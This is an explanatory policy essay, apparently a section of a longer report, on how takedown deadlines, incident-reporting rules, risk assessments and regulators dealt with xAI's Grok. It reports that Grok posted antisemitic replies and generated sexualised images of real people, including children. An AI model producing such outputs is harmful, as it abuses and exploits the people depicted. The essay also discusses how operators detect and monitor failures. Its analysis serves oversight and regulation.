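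Legal deadlines may not apply to what a chatbot posts. Most of Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 probably weren't legally terrorist content, so the one-hour rule for such content wouldn't have covered them. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, which leaves out many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. Even for images the act covers, a victim has to find and report each one. Removing identical copies doesn't help much when the bot makes a new image for every request.

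The DSA's liability protection was written for hosts of other people's posts. It is less clear whether X can rely on it for posts by Grok, which belongs to the same group of companies. If it can't, X would have a stronger reason to check Grok's replies before anyone complains.

In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. A platform can meet review targets like these and still leave illegal posts online. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X's first quarterly report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal content.

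### Do short deadlines remove too much?

A platform that can be fined for leaving a post up but not for wrongly deleting it has a reason to delete when in doubt. Each violation of the Take It Down Act can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith notes that a single complaint showing that a valid request went unanswered is enough to establish a breach. A platform that missed 1,000 valid requests could face penalties of about $53 million. The act also protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith.

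France's Constitutional Council struck down the main parts of the Avia law in June 2020. The law would have given platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal hate speech after any user reported it, and one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material after an order from the authorities. Under the 24-hour rule, the Council objected, platforms would have to judge every report without a court's help, however many arrived, and could be punished for their first mistake. It concluded that they would tend to delete whatever users reported, legal or not. Under the one-hour rule, platforms would have had to obey an order before any court could consider it.

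Supporters of deadlines can answer that the flaw was in the safeguards, not the number of hours. In August 2022 the same Council approved the French law that applies the EU's one-hour rule and provides quick access to an administrative court. Germany's former social network law also had a 24-hour limit for obviously illegal posts, but it aimed its fines at systematic failures, so a platform risked less from one wrong decision.

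India has gone further towards automation. *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes expanded duties to detect unlawful material proactively. On 25 November 2026, an official of the youth wing of the opposition Congress party asked the Delhi High Court to strike down a central part of India's automated blocking rules. Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, reports that the petition alleges Meta's systems suppress lawful political speech. Sinha attributes a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms to the rules. The court has not yet decided the case.

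Users can't contest a removal they don't know about. India's rules don't require anyone to tell users about a government takedown order, but a High Court held that natural justice requires it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). The DSA already requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and a way to complain.

Hiding a chatbot's reply by mistake doesn't silence a person, but a government that could order a chatbot's answers taken down within three hours could use that power to remove accurate answers that embarrassed it.

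### Reporting an incident to the authorities

Three newer sets of rules require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents. None applied yet when Grok posted antisemitic replies on 8 July 2025. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI two days later, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The table shows whether the same failure would count as a reportable incident under each set of rules.

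| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Would a failure like July 2025 count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | From 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or breaches of fundamental-rights law | Possibly |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not |
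| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Almost certainly not |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its reportable incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's definitions are similar. Hateful posts fall far short of these thresholds, however many people see them.

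The EU code has a broader definition, which covers serious harm to a person's mental health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A regulator could argue that a day of antisemitic abuse qualifies, while xAI could reply that offensive speech alone breaks no such law and that nobody has shown serious harm to a particular person. The sexualised images of children would make a much stronger case. The code is voluntary, but xAI signed its safety chapter. The EU's AI Act still requires developers that haven't signed to report serious incidents without undue delay.

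Even if the July failure had qualified, the 15-day deadline would have been 22 times as long as the 16 hours for which Grok kept posting. xAI apologised publicly after four days, well before a report would have been due. Reporting to the authorities doesn't stop a bot, but it can help regulators recognise a pattern, such as an operator repeatedly deploying untested changes. It could also give researchers better dates if the authorities published them.

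These deadlines also depend on when the developer discovers the incident. If a slight fault goes unnoticed for 16 days, as in the example with the fallible grader, a report due 15 days after discovery could arrive on day 31.

### Assessing the risks before launch

Under the DSA, very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies these duties, in Articles 34 and 35, as the basis of the Commission's case against X. In Britain, platforms must update their risk assessment before making any significant change to their service.

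Seven months before the "Edit Image" button arrived, 404 Media had reported that Grok would undress women in images, so an honest assessment could have exposed the danger of its image editing. But Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the DSA mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as managed. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

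The duty would probably have helped less with Grok's failures of May and July 2025. A prompt edit or a small code update doesn't look like a major new feature, and an operator won't write a risk report about a change it doesn't expect to matter. Staged releases are better suited to such changes.

A platform can assess a risk without reducing it. In a separate case about scam advertisements, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest the preliminary finding.

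Private chatbots may escape these duties. Ofcom said in February 2026 that the Online Safety Act doesn't regulate a chatbot if it lets people interact only with the bot, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. In the EU, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its enforcement log. The designation will bring ChatGPT under the duty to assess risks.

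Lawmakers can also ban a type of tool outright. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December 2026. Minnesota has passed its own ban, which xAI has sued to block. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such tools but considers Minnesota's law so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. A ban removes the need to wait for a complaint, but somebody still has to notice when a general-purpose chatbot's outputs start to violate it.

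### What regulators did about Grok's images

Ofcom acted quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January 2026, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The first contact came a week after 29 December, the usual start date for this failure. At the surge's average rate, Grok would have posted about 1.6 million sexualised images between New Year's Eve and that contact.

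X introduced its first restriction three days after Ofcom's contact, and the stronger one two days after the formal investigation began. The timing suggests that pressure from regulators may have helped. But X also faced worldwide press coverage and pressure from other governments, so nobody can tell how much sooner it acted because of Ofcom.

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. In the first months of the year, Ofcom planned to use its own accounts and devices to audit how X and Grok behaved, according to Digital Policy Alert. During its investigation, Ofcom also found a problem that had little to do with Grok: some age-restricted pornography was visible to users who hadn't proved their age. X fixed this at once. On 14 October, Ofcom dropped the child-protection duties from the case for the time being to focus on illegal content.

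The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January, 12 days after X's second restriction. It is examining whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and sent the Commission a special report before introducing the features, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). The table compares the two cases with others in the Commission's enforcement log.

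| Case | Opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom: X, over Grok | 12 January 2026 | No provisional decision by 14 October 2026 | 9 months by then |
| Commission: X, over Grok | 26 January 2026 | No preliminary findings by 6 November 2026 | 9 months by then |
| Commission: X, earlier case | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine | Nearly 24 months |
| Commission: Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine | 19 months |
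| Commission: AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine | 28 months |
| Commission: TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | TikTok suspended the features | 2 days |

Grok's image failure lasted 16 days. If the European Commission takes as long to decide this case as it took to issue its quickest fine, the decision will come in August 2027. X could then go to court, as it has over the earlier fine with the US government's support, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

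The same law can work within days, as it did with TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the app without assessing the risks. When it opened the case, the Commission also announced that it intended to order a temporary suspension, and TikTok suspended the reward features itself two days later. The Commission's log lists no similar step over Grok, but X had already restricted the images by the time that case began.

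Ofcom has no comparable power to order a quick temporary fix. It can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut off a service, but even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggests a new power to demand temporary action from a platform in urgent cases, with safeguards. For a failure that lasts days, such a power would matter more than a larger fine.

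Slow cases can still influence what companies do next. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6%. Griffiths argues that fines this large make executives think about safety. But so far Ofcom has collected £135,000 of the more than £7 million in fines it has imposed under the Online Safety Act. It imposed most of those fines on small foreign services, and Griffiths expects that larger companies are more likely to pay.

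### What would a rule about detection require?

Existing deadlines mostly start when a company receives a notice or discovers a problem, so a company can delay its deadline by not looking for failures. A rule meant to speed up detection would start the deadline at the first harmful output and require a minimum level of monitoring, such as a daily check of a random sample of the bot's public replies. The DSA forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post, but a duty to sample a company's own chatbot's replies would be much narrower and threaten privacy less.

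The operator would have to record when each change to the model, prompt or code went live. After a failure, it would add when the earliest harmful reply it could find was posted, when the first complaint or alarm came in, when staff recognised the fault and when the bot stopped. Incident reports under the EU code should already include the start and end dates of a serious incident, whereas those under SB 53 need only include its date. Neither is enough to separate the time taken to detect a failure from the time taken to respond. A log with these times would show when xAI's staff first saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July 2025, and what they did in the hours before Grok stopped.

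Some of the systems needed to track delays already exist. The FTC suggests giving each removal request under the Take It Down Act a number so that victims can track it. X already sends Ofcom quarterly figures on how fast it reviews reports, and a regulator could similarly ask how long each failure took to detect.

A company facing a penalty for slow detection would have a reason to report that a failure began later than it did. Regulators would therefore need access to the original logs and to copies of deleted replies. A company shouldn't keep sexual images of children in an ordinary archive, but it could keep the post's ID number, the times it was posted and removed, and its final view count.

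The rule would also have to distinguish failures from false alarms, because an operator that had to report every false alarm might make its monitor less sensitive. Requiring operators to record every alarm but report only confirmed failures would avoid that, provided the regulator occasionally checked the alarms operators dismissed.
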